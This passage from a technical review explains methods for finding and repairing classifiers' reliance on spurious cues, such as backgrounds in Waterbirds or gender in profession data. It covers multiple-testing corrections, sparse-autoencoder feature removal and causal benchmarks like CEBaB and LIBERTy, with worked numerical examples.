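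Suppose a network labels 40 waterbirds as landbirds and 20 landbirds as waterbirds. In the 40 waterbirds, the corrective step switches "sea" on 30 times and never switches it off, which gives 30/40 = 0.75. In the 20 landbirds, it switches "sea" off 12 times and on once, which gives (12 − 1)/20 = 0.55. The bias score is the average of the two, 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag any concept that scores above 0.55.

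The score is based on the assumption that a missed waterbird still has the features of a waterbird, so the network was probably relying on something else that the image lacked, such as water in the background. This assumption fails for the first misclassified zebra in the invented example from the beginning. Its stripes were faint, so the corrective step would add stripes, which are a legitimate concept. The threshold gives some protection, since a concept that the step adds to every missed zebra but never removes from a false positive has a score of only 0.5. But stripes would pass the threshold if the network also mistook the blotches of hunting dogs for stripes.

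Vitry and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which a known attribute matched the label in 95% of the training images:

- **Waterbirds**, which combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water.
- **CelebA**, which contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the correlated attribute is gender.
- **Colored MNIST**, which contains handwritten digits, each with its own usual colour.

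On Waterbirds, they flagged an average of 4.3 concepts per network. Of these, 97.7% had a statistically significant association with the background, but so did 79.0% of the other pairs of concept and background. The strength of the association is more informative, averaging 0.39 for the flagged concepts and 0.15 for the others on a scale from 0 to 1. The patches for one flagged concept showed bamboo-like vegetation, and those for another showed open water.

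The method did less well at finding gender. On CelebA, the average association was 0.16 for flagged concepts and 0.12 for others. Vitry and colleagues attribute this to the small patches, because evidence of gender is spread over the whole face. Some flagged concepts represented eyes with make-up or the shape of the hairline, which are plausible substitutes for gender. But one concept flagged for the class "blond" showed long blond hair. The researchers suspect that it represents length. If it represents colour instead, the network should be using it.

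Colored MNIST provides the only figures for false alarms on unbiased networks. On these networks, the method flagged an average of 1.4 concepts when colour and digit were correlated in the images used for the audit, and 2.1 when they were not. On biased networks it flagged 2.7 to 5.7, so an auditor who finds two flagged concepts could have either kind of network. No concept in the unbiased networks scored above 0.7, so a higher threshold would prevent these false alarms, but it would also miss more real biases. The method already missed some of the ten usual colours, and it never flagged grey for the digit nine.

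To check that the networks used the flagged concepts, Vitry and colleagues removed those concepts from the activations. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. On CelebA, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Removing random concepts there gave an average of 45.4%, but the standard deviation was 17.9 points, so this comparison is less convincing.

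### Biases without counterexamples

A method that finds biases from a network's errors needs images that break the learned association. If every waterbird in the audit set is on water, a network that relies on water won't miss any of them because of the background, so there will be no false negatives to reveal that reliance. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) presents BEE, a method that avoids this problem by examining the classifier's weights.

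BEE requires a model such as CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors in the same space. The auditor trains a linear classifier on these vectors, starting each class's weights at the vector for its name. During training, the weights for "fire truck" may move towards other things that appear in the photographs. To find out which, the auditor uses automatic captions to list what the images contain, removes anything related to a class, and scores each remaining concept for each class *k*:

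score = *wₖ* · *c* − (the smallest *wⱼ* · *c* for any class *j*)

Here *w* stands for a class's learned weights and *c* for the vector of the concept's name. A high score means the weights favour the concept much more for this class than for at least one other.

Păduraru and colleagues applied BEE to CLIP with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, to Waterbirds and CelebA, and to two text collections, one of online comments and one of medical notes on chest X-rays. For ImageNet, BEE linked "firemen" to the class "fire truck", and they tested this link on generated images. The classifier recognised the peafowl in all 1,000 images of a peafowl alone. In 1,000 images of a peafowl with firemen, it recognised the peafowl in only 5.3% and labelled 93.4% "fire truck". This is strong evidence for the link, as long as the image generator did not also add fire trucks.

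Tests of striking examples like this one don't give a hit rate for the whole list. BEE can also raise false alarms, because it always selects some concepts for every class, even if the classifier has no spurious associations. It ranks the concepts by score and sets the cutoff where the score curve falls furthest below a straight line between its ends.

### Ten thousand candidates and 500 false finds

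The more concepts an auditor tests, the more will look important by chance. If an auditor tests 10,000 concepts that have no real effect and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, about 500 of the concepts will pass.

The problem remains even when some concepts have real effects. If 100 of the 10,000 concepts have an effect and the test detects 80 of them, the auditor also gets about 495 false positives from the other 9,900. About 86% of the roughly 575 concepts on the list are false positives.

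The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.05 and 10,000 candidates, an auditor would accept only p-values below 0.000005. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it also rejects many real effects. An auditor who plans to examine every finding more closely can tolerate a few false positives, and may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives on the list.

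The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common way to limit it. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last one that satisfies

*p*₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (*i* / *m*) × *q*

where *i* is its position in the list, *m* the number of tests and *q* the acceptable share of false finds. All results up to that position pass. With 10,000 tests and *q* = 0.1, for instance, the 80th p-value would have to be at most 0.0008. Around 8 of the 9,900 ineffective concepts would have a p-value that small by chance, which is about a tenth of the 80 finds.

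### From patterns in the text to reliance in the model

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) combine this correction with a test of whether a text classifier relies on what they find. Their main example is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers have known for years that the dataset contains clues unrelated to this task. For example, words such as "never" are more common in contradictions.

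UNMASK needs labelled texts, the trained classifier and two language models. Ravuru and Srivastava used GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. The procedure is as follows:

1. **Propose patterns.** A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. From 5,000 examples, this produced 625 candidates.
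2. **Repair and merge.** The language models correct faulty code, and the program merges patterns that describe nearly the same texts. This left 172.
3. **Test the data.** In one part of the data, a statistical test checks each pattern against each label, with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The 172 patterns and three labels make 516 tests, so about 26 would pass by chance at the 5% level without a correction.
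4. **Repeat on new data.** Associations that pass must also hold in the rest of the data. After further filtering, the program keeps the ten best patterns.
5. **Screen the classifier.** Among texts for which the pattern's usual label is wrong, check whether the classifier predicts that label more often when the pattern is present.
6. **Edit the text.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, UNMASK counts the classifier as relying on the pattern.

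Steps 1 to 4 describe the data, and the last two concern the classifier. On MNLI, the final test confirmed 9 of the 10 patterns for the language model BERT and 6 for RoBERTa, a related model with more extensive pretraining. The table shows five of the ten patterns, with changes in percentage points.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change after removal | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
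| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradicts | 3.35 | −6.7 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | no | no |

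An odds ratio of 10 means that the odds of the label are ten times as high when the pattern is present. Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as proof that a classifier may ignore even a strong association in its training data. The three patterns that affected only BERT are better evidence for this. Removing the pattern in the last row lowered the probability by 7.4 points, more than removing some of the patterns that passed the significance test. That pattern occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples for the drop to reach significance.

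Finding the known biases in MNLI is encouraging but not a very demanding test, because GPT-4o may have seen published descriptions of them. The second dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments that people labelled as toxic or not. UNMASK reduced 1,695 candidate patterns to 10, and the final test confirmed all 10 for both models. Six of the patterns contained terms for groups of people, such as "black" or "muslim", and together they covered six of the eight groups that the dataset's creators had labelled, missing only men and women. The ten single words with the strongest statistical association were all insults and covered none of the groups.

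The pattern with the largest effect on CivilComments was the presence of derogatory words such as "idiot". Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 percentage points. But an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, so this is a doubtful example of a spurious association.

Ravuru and Srivastava report no false-alarm rate for classifiers known to be free of bias. The closest check used two datasets of film reviews, in which the program selected words such as "awful" and "excellent". The final test confirmed none of the five patterns it could test in one dataset and none of the eight in the other, with average changes below 1 point. They consider this the correct result, because such words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. However, the edited reviews had to keep their sentiment, so they presumably expressed the same opinion in other words. The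 result therefore shows that the classifier did not depend on particular words, but not how often the test would wrongly confirm a pattern that a classifier ignores.

The edits are another source of error. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. If a text contained several patterns, GPT-4o usually removed them together, so the effect of one pattern may include the effects of others. UNMASK also can't find a bias that nobody could express as a short piece of code, such as a preference for a topic or style.

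### Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

Sparse autoencoders provide even longer lists of candidates, often tens of thousands of features. Many of these features are correlated, so a feature can appear to matter only because it tends to be active together with one that does. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses both problems with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features.

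A knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but it provides no information about the label beyond what the real features already contain. Enkhbayar puts all the originals and knockoffs into one regression that predicts the label, then compares the weight of each original, *βⱼ*, with the weight of its copy, *β̃ⱼ*:

*Wⱼ* = |*βⱼ*| − |*β̃ⱼ*|

If a feature adds nothing to the others, it is no better than its copy, and *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with a strongly negative *W* therefore gives an estimate of how many useless features have a strongly positive one. The method uses the lowest threshold *t* for which

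(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

Suppose *q* is 0.1. At a threshold of 0.1, 150 features have a *W* of at least 0.1 and 20 have a *W* of −0.1 or less. The estimated share of false finds is (20 + 1)/150, or 14%, which is above *q*. At a threshold of 0.2, 100 features have a *W* of at least 0.2 and 8 have a *W* of −0.2 or less. The estimated share is then (8 + 1)/100, or 9%, so the 100 features pass.

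Enkhbayar applied the method to Pythia-70M, a small language model, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. Generating the knockoffs requires an estimate of how the features vary together, which is stable only with more examples than features. The experiment therefore used only the 512 features with the highest average activation, on 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. With *q* = 0.1, the method selected 129 features. If its assumptions hold, at most about 13 of these are expected to be false finds.

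The main assumption is that the knockoffs imitate the real features accurately. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, although the features of a sparse autoencoder are never negative and many are exactly zero on most inputs. One of the selected features was active on only 5% of the sentences. The regression might distinguish such a feature from its normally distributed copy even if the feature had nothing to do with sentiment, and the 10% limit might then not hold. The experiment had no features with known effects that could be used to check this.

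Even with perfect knockoffs, the limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so a particular list can contain more than 10% false finds. The limit also doesn't cover the features that fail. Some of these may have a real effect that was too weak to detect, or may share their information with a feature that passed, although Enkhbayar describes this 75% as carrying no relevant signal.

The 129 features are associated with the labels that people gave the reviews, but this does not show that Pythia uses them. An auditor could replace these labels with the model's own answers, so that the selected features are at least associated with its behaviour. The auditor could then test the features by removing or injecting them, with the usual control interventions. These tests also need a correction for multiple testing. Removing 129 features one at a time and accepting results at the 5% level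 would produce about six false positives even if none of the features had an effect.

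## Testing a diagnosis by repairing the model

If a classifier misses zebras on lawns because it relies on dry grass, ending that reliance should reduce errors on new photographs where the two no longer go together, without impairing other abilities, such as telling zebras from horses. A repair is a harder test of a diagnosis than correcting single errors by injection, because the same change has to work on images not used in the diagnosis, including those the network already classified correctly.

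### Accuracy in the worst group

The auditor divides the test images into groups by label and suspected cue: zebras in dry grass, zebras on lawns, dogs in dry grass and dogs on lawns. Average accuracy can hide poor accuracy in a small group. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test images follow the association and 50 break it. A network that gets 98% of the 950 and 40% of the 50 right averages 95.1%. A repair that changes these figures to 96% and 80% raises the average only to 95.2%. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups.

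As a control, the auditor also removes unrelated concepts, as Vitry and colleagues did with random ones. The auditor can check for damage elsewhere by testing an ability unrelated to the association. Karvonen and Marks, for example, used a general knowledge test after neutralising race and gender in hiring decisions.

### Letting people choose what to remove

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) present SHIFT, a repair method in which people decide which features a classifier should not use. They tested it on short biographies with labels for profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so the labels gave the classifier no reason to learn profession instead of gender. The classifier was a linear one that used the activations of the language model Pythia-70M. The repair has four steps:

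1. **Find the influential features.** Sparse autoencoders break down the activations at many points in the model. For each feature, the researchers estimate how much the classifier's confidence in the right label would change if the feature were zero. They average the gradient over ten points between zero and the feature's actual strength, because a single slope can mislead. This produced 67 features.
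2. **Judge them.** The researchers looked at the texts on which each feature was strongest and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated words in women's biographies.
3. **Remove them.** They set the 55 features to zero.
4. **Train further, if necessary.** They continued training on the same male professors and female nurses to restore any lost ability.

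They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the answer matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
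| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two columns also imply that the removal raised accuracy on female professors and male nurses, who don't fit the association, from about 24.5% to 84.5%. Accuracy on male professors and female nurses, who do fit it, fell from about 99% to 92.5%. One would expect this pattern if gender caused the errors.

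Gender still predicted profession perfectly in the biographies used for further training, so the classifier could have returned to using it. Instead, the match with gender fell slightly, which suggests that little usable information about gender remained.

Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the unintended cue in advance. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the people who judged the features had also designed the gender association. They worked without gender labels, but they presumably recognised a gender feature more readily than an auditor who didn't suspect one would. Removing 55 random features from the same 67 would show how much their judgement contributed. People also can't remove a cue that the autoencoders fail to capture, and these autoencoders left 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

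### A benchmark based on SHIFT

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned this experiment into an automatic score in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders. The test, Spurious Correlation Removal, starts with a probe trained on data in which profession and gender go together. No person judges the features. Instead, the program trains another probe to recognise gender, sets the features that contribute most to it to zero, and runs the original probe on balanced data without retraining it. The score is

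(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy without the bias − accuracy before)

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains that a score of 1 means the removal recovers all the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation, and 0 means it recovers none. On this scale, the human judgements in SHIFT would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

A high score requires a small group of features to capture gender completely and carry little information about profession. The researchers bias the probe deliberately, so the diagnosis is correct from the start and a low score reflects a poor repair.

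Recent scores are well below 1. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested a published autoencoder with about 65,000 features for the language model Gemma 2 2B. It scored 0.174 when the program removed 10 features and 0.351 when the program removed 500. An auditor who correctly blamed the spurious cue and removed 10 features would recover only about 17% of the lost accuracy.

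The score is also unreliable. Chanin repeated the test with different random seeds and estimated that two scores from single runs must differ by 0.031 with 10 features removed, or by 0.086 with 500, for the difference to mean much. He then used artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which are built from 16,384 known features. Because the features were known, he could construct an autoencoder that represented the 4,096 most common ones perfectly. When 10 features were removed, this autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. When 500 were removed, better autoencoders generally scored worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between score and quality.

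One possible reason is that a good autoencoder needs only one or two features to represent the spurious cue. Removing a fixed number of features then deletes many unrelated ones, including some that the probe needs. Chanin advises researchers to stop using the score, but *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) still uses it to compare a new training method with the standard one. It reports that the new method was consistently better on Pythia-160M. On Gemma 2 2B, the standard method was slightly better when about 110 or fewer features were active per input, and the new method was better when more were active. Such small differences are hard to interpret.

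### Penalising reliance on a direction

Instead of deleting a concept from the activations, an auditor can train the upper part of the network to stop responding to it. Dreyer and colleagues continue training a finished network with an extra term in the loss:

λ(∇*t*(*h*) · *v*)²

Here *v* is the concept direction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in brackets is the slope of the output along *v*, which TCAV also uses. A slope of 0.4 gives a penalty of 0.16λ, and reducing it to 0.1 lowers the penalty to 0.01λ. The researchers freeze the layer that contains *v* and all earlier layers, because further training there could change what the direction represents.

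They compared the penalty with projection, which sets the reading along *v* to its average for images without the cue. They planted the cues in the first three datasets, but in the celebrity portraits, collars were already rare among blond people, so the network used them as evidence against blond hair. The table shows the accuracy of VGG-16.

| Images and cue | Test images | Original | Projection | Gradient penalty |
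|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, brightness | Without cue | 78.8% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| | With cue | 49.8% | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Skin images, hidden message | Without cue | 76.2% | 75.1% | 74.3% |
| | With cue | 34.9% | 49.0% | 57.0% |
| Everyday photographs, timestamp | Without cue | 68.7% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| | With cue | 43.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Portraits, collar | Without cue | 93.7% | 56.6% | 93.6% |
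| | With cue | 82.8% | 60.8% | 92.6% |

Both methods greatly reduced the harm from brightness and timestamps. Projection ruined the portrait classifier, presumably because the collar direction also carried information about hair. The penalty avoided this, but it recovered only about half of the lost accuracy on the skin images.

Dreyer and colleagues also report that TCAV scores moved towards the neutral value of 0.5, for example from 0.86 to 0.52 for the X-rays. This is weaker evidence than the accuracies, because the penalty directly reduces the slopes used to calculate the TCAV score.

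The penalty can also target one class. The timestamps had appeared only on photographs of tench, a kind of fish, but the network uses similar features to recognise classes such as "digital clock" and "scoreboard", and projection made it worse at recognising them. Penalising only the "tench" score preserved accuracy on these classes, while penalising every class had much the same side effects as projection.

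The choice of direction strongly affected the outcome. On the three planted cues, the repair improved accuracy less with directions from classifiers than with correlation-based directions. Each cue did cause the errors, so an auditor who had tried only a poor direction could have rejected a correct diagnosis.

### Suppressing a concept only when necessary

A class-specific penalty requires further training. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues instead leave the network unchanged and apply projection only to some images. Their motivating example is a network that uses hurdles to recognise horses. Hurdles have something in common with stripes, so deleting the hurdle direction from every image could make zebras harder to recognise. Their method can apply the projection only when the network predicts "horse", when a detector finds a hurdle, or when both conditions hold.

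This prevents much of the damage. In one experiment, a ResNet18 learned to associate ten background objects with one of ten kinds of synthetic bird. Deleting all ten directions from every image reduced its accuracy on birds without these objects from 93.3% to 3.6%. When the program required both conditions, accuracy stayed at 93.3%. Another experiment used skin images with three naturally occurring cues: band-aids, skin markers and reflections. Suppressing these cues in every image lowered another ResNet18's accuracy on images without them from 83.3% to 61.0%, while conditional suppression left it at 83.0%.

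But a repair that never activated would preserve accuracy just as well, so the auditor must also check whether it corrects the errors it was meant to correct. Bareeva and colleagues did so with two kinds of synthetic bird, A and B. They added a green box to a third of the training images of A and relabeled those images as B. The networks learned to classify any image with the box as B.

| Network | Suppression of the box | Accuracy without box | Accuracy with box |
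|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | None | 98.8% | 12.1% |
| | In every image | 40.1% | 100.0% |
| | Only when detected | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | None | 98.8% | 27.3% |
| | In every image | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| | Only when detected | 95.2% | 3.0% |

ResNet18 had lost the ability to tell the birds apart, although its 100% score looks like a perfect repair. Its other published scores match those of a network that labels every image "A". After the same operation, VGG16's scores match those of a network that labels every image "B". The test images with the box all seem to show birds of kind A, so ResNet18 got them all right and VGG16 got them all wrong.

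The 97.0% for conditional suppression is ambiguous in the same way, because ResNet18 may now predict "A" whenever the detector finds a box. Testing the model on birds of kind B with a box would show whether its prediction depends on the bird. The box did cause the errors, so the failure in VGG16 is not evidence against the diagnosis.

Conditions can also prevent a repair that would have helped. On skin images with artificially added reflections, blanket suppression raised VGG16's accuracy from 20.1% to 56.8%, but requiring both conditions raised it only to 27.4%. Bareeva and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the method sometimes failing to detect when suppression is needed.

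### Concept bottleneck models

Unlike the networks discussed so far, a concept bottleneck model has built-in concepts, so the auditor doesn't have to find them. Its lower part gives each concept a score, and a simple upper layer calculates the answer from these scores alone. An expert can therefore correct a score while the model is in use. If a radiologist marks a lesion that the model missed, the diagnosis may change from benign to malignant.

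Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, point out that such corrections do not stop the error from recurring. A correction changes one score for one image. It does not change the part of the model that calculates the scores or the weights that turn them into an answer. If the model tends to give faint lesions the wrong score, it will still tend to do so on new images. If the weight on dry grass is too large, there may be no wrong score to correct.

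Their alternative, CBDebug, starts with an expert who marks the concepts that the model should not use. The program removes these concepts and retrains the model as follows:

1. **Label.** Record the original model's scores for the unwanted concepts on every training image. Nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand.
2. **Reweight.** Make a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, which breaks their association with the unwanted concepts. Train a classifier to estimate the probability *η* that a given combination of label and concept scores comes from the shuffled copy. The image's weight in retraining is *η* / (1 − *η*).
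3. **Augment.** Add pictures of unwanted concepts to images that follow the association, such as a patch of bamboo to a waterbird on water, without changing the label.

Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, and 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the data but only 25% of the shuffled copy. With an ideal classifier, each of these images has a weight of 25 / 47.5, or about 0.53. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the data and 25% of the copy, so each has a weight of 10. Weights this large can make training unstable because they give a few images so much influence, so the method also augments the data.

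Six people each marked the concepts they considered spurious in two kinds of model. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts as typical image patches, while Post-hoc CBM uses 10 to 30 named concepts. The table shows average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, which contains everyday photographs in different contexts.

| Model and data | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
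|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

CBDebug gave the best result in each row, but the 51.9% has a standard deviation of 16.2 points, and on that dataset reweighting without augmentation did slightly better, at 55.6%. Average accuracy can also fall. In a test on CelebA, where a language model rather than people marked the concepts, it dropped from 76.2% to 68.7% while worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%.

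Removal alone worsened Post-hoc CBM's performance on the worst group, even though background is a known shortcut in Waterbirds. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that this model, which has few concepts, had relied so heavily on the background that it made little use of the birds' own features, so removing the background left it with little to use in its predictions.

### Substitute cues

Ordinary retraining helped so little partly because the models switched to other cues that carried the same information. Before the repair, the strongest concepts in a Post-hoc CBM trained on Waterbirds included forest for landbirds and lake for waterbirds. After the marked background concepts were removed and the model was retrained in the ordinary way, bamboo and water were among the strongest. The background still predicted the label in the training data, so retraining did not push the model to use features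 of the birds instead.

A correct diagnosis can look wrong if the model replaces the removed concept with another. If worst-group accuracy stays low after an auditor removes "forest", the model may never have relied on forests, or it may have switched to bamboo. The auditor should therefore list the most influential concepts again after every repair and retraining. SHIFT avoided this problem in the test with biographies, perhaps because the researchers had removed so many features related to gender.

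After retraining with CBDebug, the strongest concepts for waterbirds were a duck-like body, a hooked seabird beak, and orange wings, eyes and nape. Enouen and Galhotra consider these concepts more robust, but orange wings are not an obvious mark of a waterbird and may be another accident of the training data. Worst-group accuracy would not reveal this because the groups differ only in background.

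### Successful and failed repairs

A repair that raises worst-group accuracy and leaves everything else intact may still have worked for a different reason than the auditor thinks. Suppose a classifier relies on the yellow light of the savannah rather than the dry grass that usually appears with it. A direction built from ordinary photographs of dry grass will probably also represent some of the light. Removing that direction then corrects the errors on lawns, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the classifier relied on the grass. To test the two features separately, the auditor needs photographs of animals in dry grass under grey skies and on lawns in yellow light. If only the light affects the original network's predictions, the diagnosis was wrong even though the repair worked.

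When a repair fails, the auditor should check the direction before rejecting the diagnosis. Pahde and colleagues describe a way to improve the direction with little labelling. They compute it from the few images known to contain the cue, rank the remaining images by their score along it, and have people inspect the highest-ranked ones. The newly found examples and corrected labels then give a better direction, and the process can be repeated.

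Better labels do not always separate the cue from valid features. Pahde and colleagues warn that a melanoma network may represent a lesion's colours together with natural variation in skin tone. Removing skin tone from such a network could make it worse at detecting melanoma, even if skin tone had caused its errors.

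## Checking concept effects against known causal effects

A repair can succeed even if the auditor misjudged how strongly the model relied on the cue, and a search can rank a planted bias first without measuring its size. To check whether a method correctly measures the size of a concept's effect, researchers need cases where they know the true effect. Two text benchmarks provide these by pairing each text with a version in which a chosen concept is different. Researchers run the model on both versions and compare the change in its output with the change the method predicts.

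### Average and individual effects

Suppose a screening model reads job applications and gives each one a probability of "recommended". Let *f*(*X*) be this probability for an application *X*, and let *C* be a concept such as education. The average effect of changing *C* from *c* to *c*′ is

E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*′)] − E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*)]

where E stands for the average over applications. The expression do(*C* = *c*′) denotes an intervention, which sets the concept to *c*′ whatever would normally have determined it. This is different from picking out the applications in which *C* already equals *c*′.

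The individual effect concerns a single application *x*:

E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*′, *U* = *u*)] − *f*(*x*)

Here *u* stands for the background factors, all the other circumstances that shaped this application, such as the applicant's motives and way of telling a story. These stay fixed, so the formula compares the applicant with the same person in a world where *C* had been different. As with TCAV's slopes, individual effects can cancel out when averaged.

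Imagine a population in which gender affects education, age affects both education and experience, and education also affects experience. The model ignores gender and age and calculates the probability as

0.10 + 0.15 × education + 0.10 × experience

with education on a scale from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate) and experience from 0 to 2.

An auditor estimating the effect of a master's degree might compare the average scores of applicants with a master's and applicants who stopped at a bachelor's. If the first group is one step higher on education and 0.7 steps higher on experience, its average score is 0.22 higher. But the applicants with a master's are also older, and age accounts for 0.4 of the 0.7 steps. Age is a confounder, a common cause of the concept and of something else that affects the output. Giving the same people a master's would raise their experience by only 0.3 steps and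 their scores by 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18.

Experience, by contrast, is a mediator, because education changes experience, which then changes the score. To measure the full effect of education, the auditor has to hold age constant but let experience change with education.

### Letting the consequences change

The same reasoning applies to gender. A woman with a bachelor's degree (1) and medium experience (1) has a score of 0.35. Suppose that as a man she would have had a master's (2) and more experience (2). Her score would then be 0.60, so the total effect of gender is 0.25, although the model never uses gender. If the auditor changes only the word "woman" in the application, the score stays at 0.35, so the direct effect is zero.

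Changing a concept inside the network usually comes closer to measuring its direct effect than its total effect. An auditor who neutralises or reverses a gender direction leaves the activations for "bachelor's degree" in place, unless the network links the two or the direction also carries information about education. If gender affects the outcome only through education, a result of zero would be correct for the direct effect but wrong for the total effect.

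Whether an auditor needs the direct or the total effect depends on the question. An employer who wants to know whether the model treats otherwise identical applicants alike needs the direct effect. Karvonen and Marks measured something close to the direct effect when they changed the names on résumés. A researcher who wants to know how much the model passes on existing inequalities in education needs the total effect. An internal edit can be fairly compared with a benchmark only if both concern the same kind of effect.

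### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, the first large benchmark of this kind made from natural text. They took 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking website OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to change one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep the others the same. Each aspect could be positive, negative or absent from the review. In one example, praise for the lobster becomes criticism while the fine decor and the rude waiter remain, and the overall rating drops from four stars to two.

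The resulting collection had 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects in each text and five rated it from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

They then trained the language model BERT to predict the star ratings. The training set contained at most one version of each review, so that the model could not learn the effects directly from pairs of versions. The table shows the average effect of changing an aspect from negative to positive.

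| Aspect | Change in people's ratings | Change in BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 stars | +1.90 stars |
| Service | +0.98 stars | +1.42 stars |
| Ambiance | +0.93 stars | +1.27 stars |
| Noise | +0.72 stars | +0.75 stars |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, but service affects BERT almost one and a half times as strongly as it affects people. An explanation of BERT should give the effect of service as 1.42, because that figure describes the model's behavior, even though 0.98 describes diners better.

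The benchmark compared six explanation methods with a simple form of matching, which doesn't use the model's internals. To estimate how the model's output for a review would change if the food were bad, matching finds another original review with bad food and the same service, ambiance and noise, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. The benchmark measured errors in the direction of the estimated effects across the five star ratings, errors in their overall size, and their distance from the true effects, which reflects both direction and size.

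Matching captured both the direction and size of effects better than almost every other method. Only two other methods, INLP and a regression, equalled the best result on any measure. INLP repeatedly projects out the directions that reveal a concept, and it tied with matching on the direction of effects. The regression predicts the model's output from the labelled aspects.

The comparison somewhat favored matching, which used the aspect's intended new value and predicted labels for all the other aspects, while TCAV used neither. For a given review, the adapted version of TCAV returned the same slopes whether the aspect was to become positive or be removed, so it was unlikely to be right about both changes. The result is therefore weaker evidence against concept directions in general, but it is still evidence against interpreting TCAV's slopes as the effect of a particular change.

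### Counterfactuals from a causal graph

Reviews have only four aspects, which do not cause one another, so total and direct effects coincide. The human edits are also only a proxy for what the same diner would have written after a different meal. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replace the editors with an explicit causal model that generates both versions of each text. For job applications, the procedure is as follows:

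1. Draw a graph of which concepts affect which. Gender, race and age affect education, for example, while age and education affect experience.
2. Write an equation for each concept. Education is 0.4 × (race + age + gender) plus random noise, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3. Experience is 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education plus noise, rounded in the same way from 0 to 2.
3. Draw the remaining background factors at random. One is a persona, with details such as the applicant's reason for choosing the career. The other is a template for the structure of the text, taken from a real personal statement.
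4. Give the concept values, persona and template to the language model GPT-4o, which writes the application. The researchers set its temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word and chance plays no part in the wording.
5. Change one concept, keep the noise, persona and template, and recalculate everything that the concept affects.
6. Have GPT-4o write the application again from the new values, then run the audited model on both versions.

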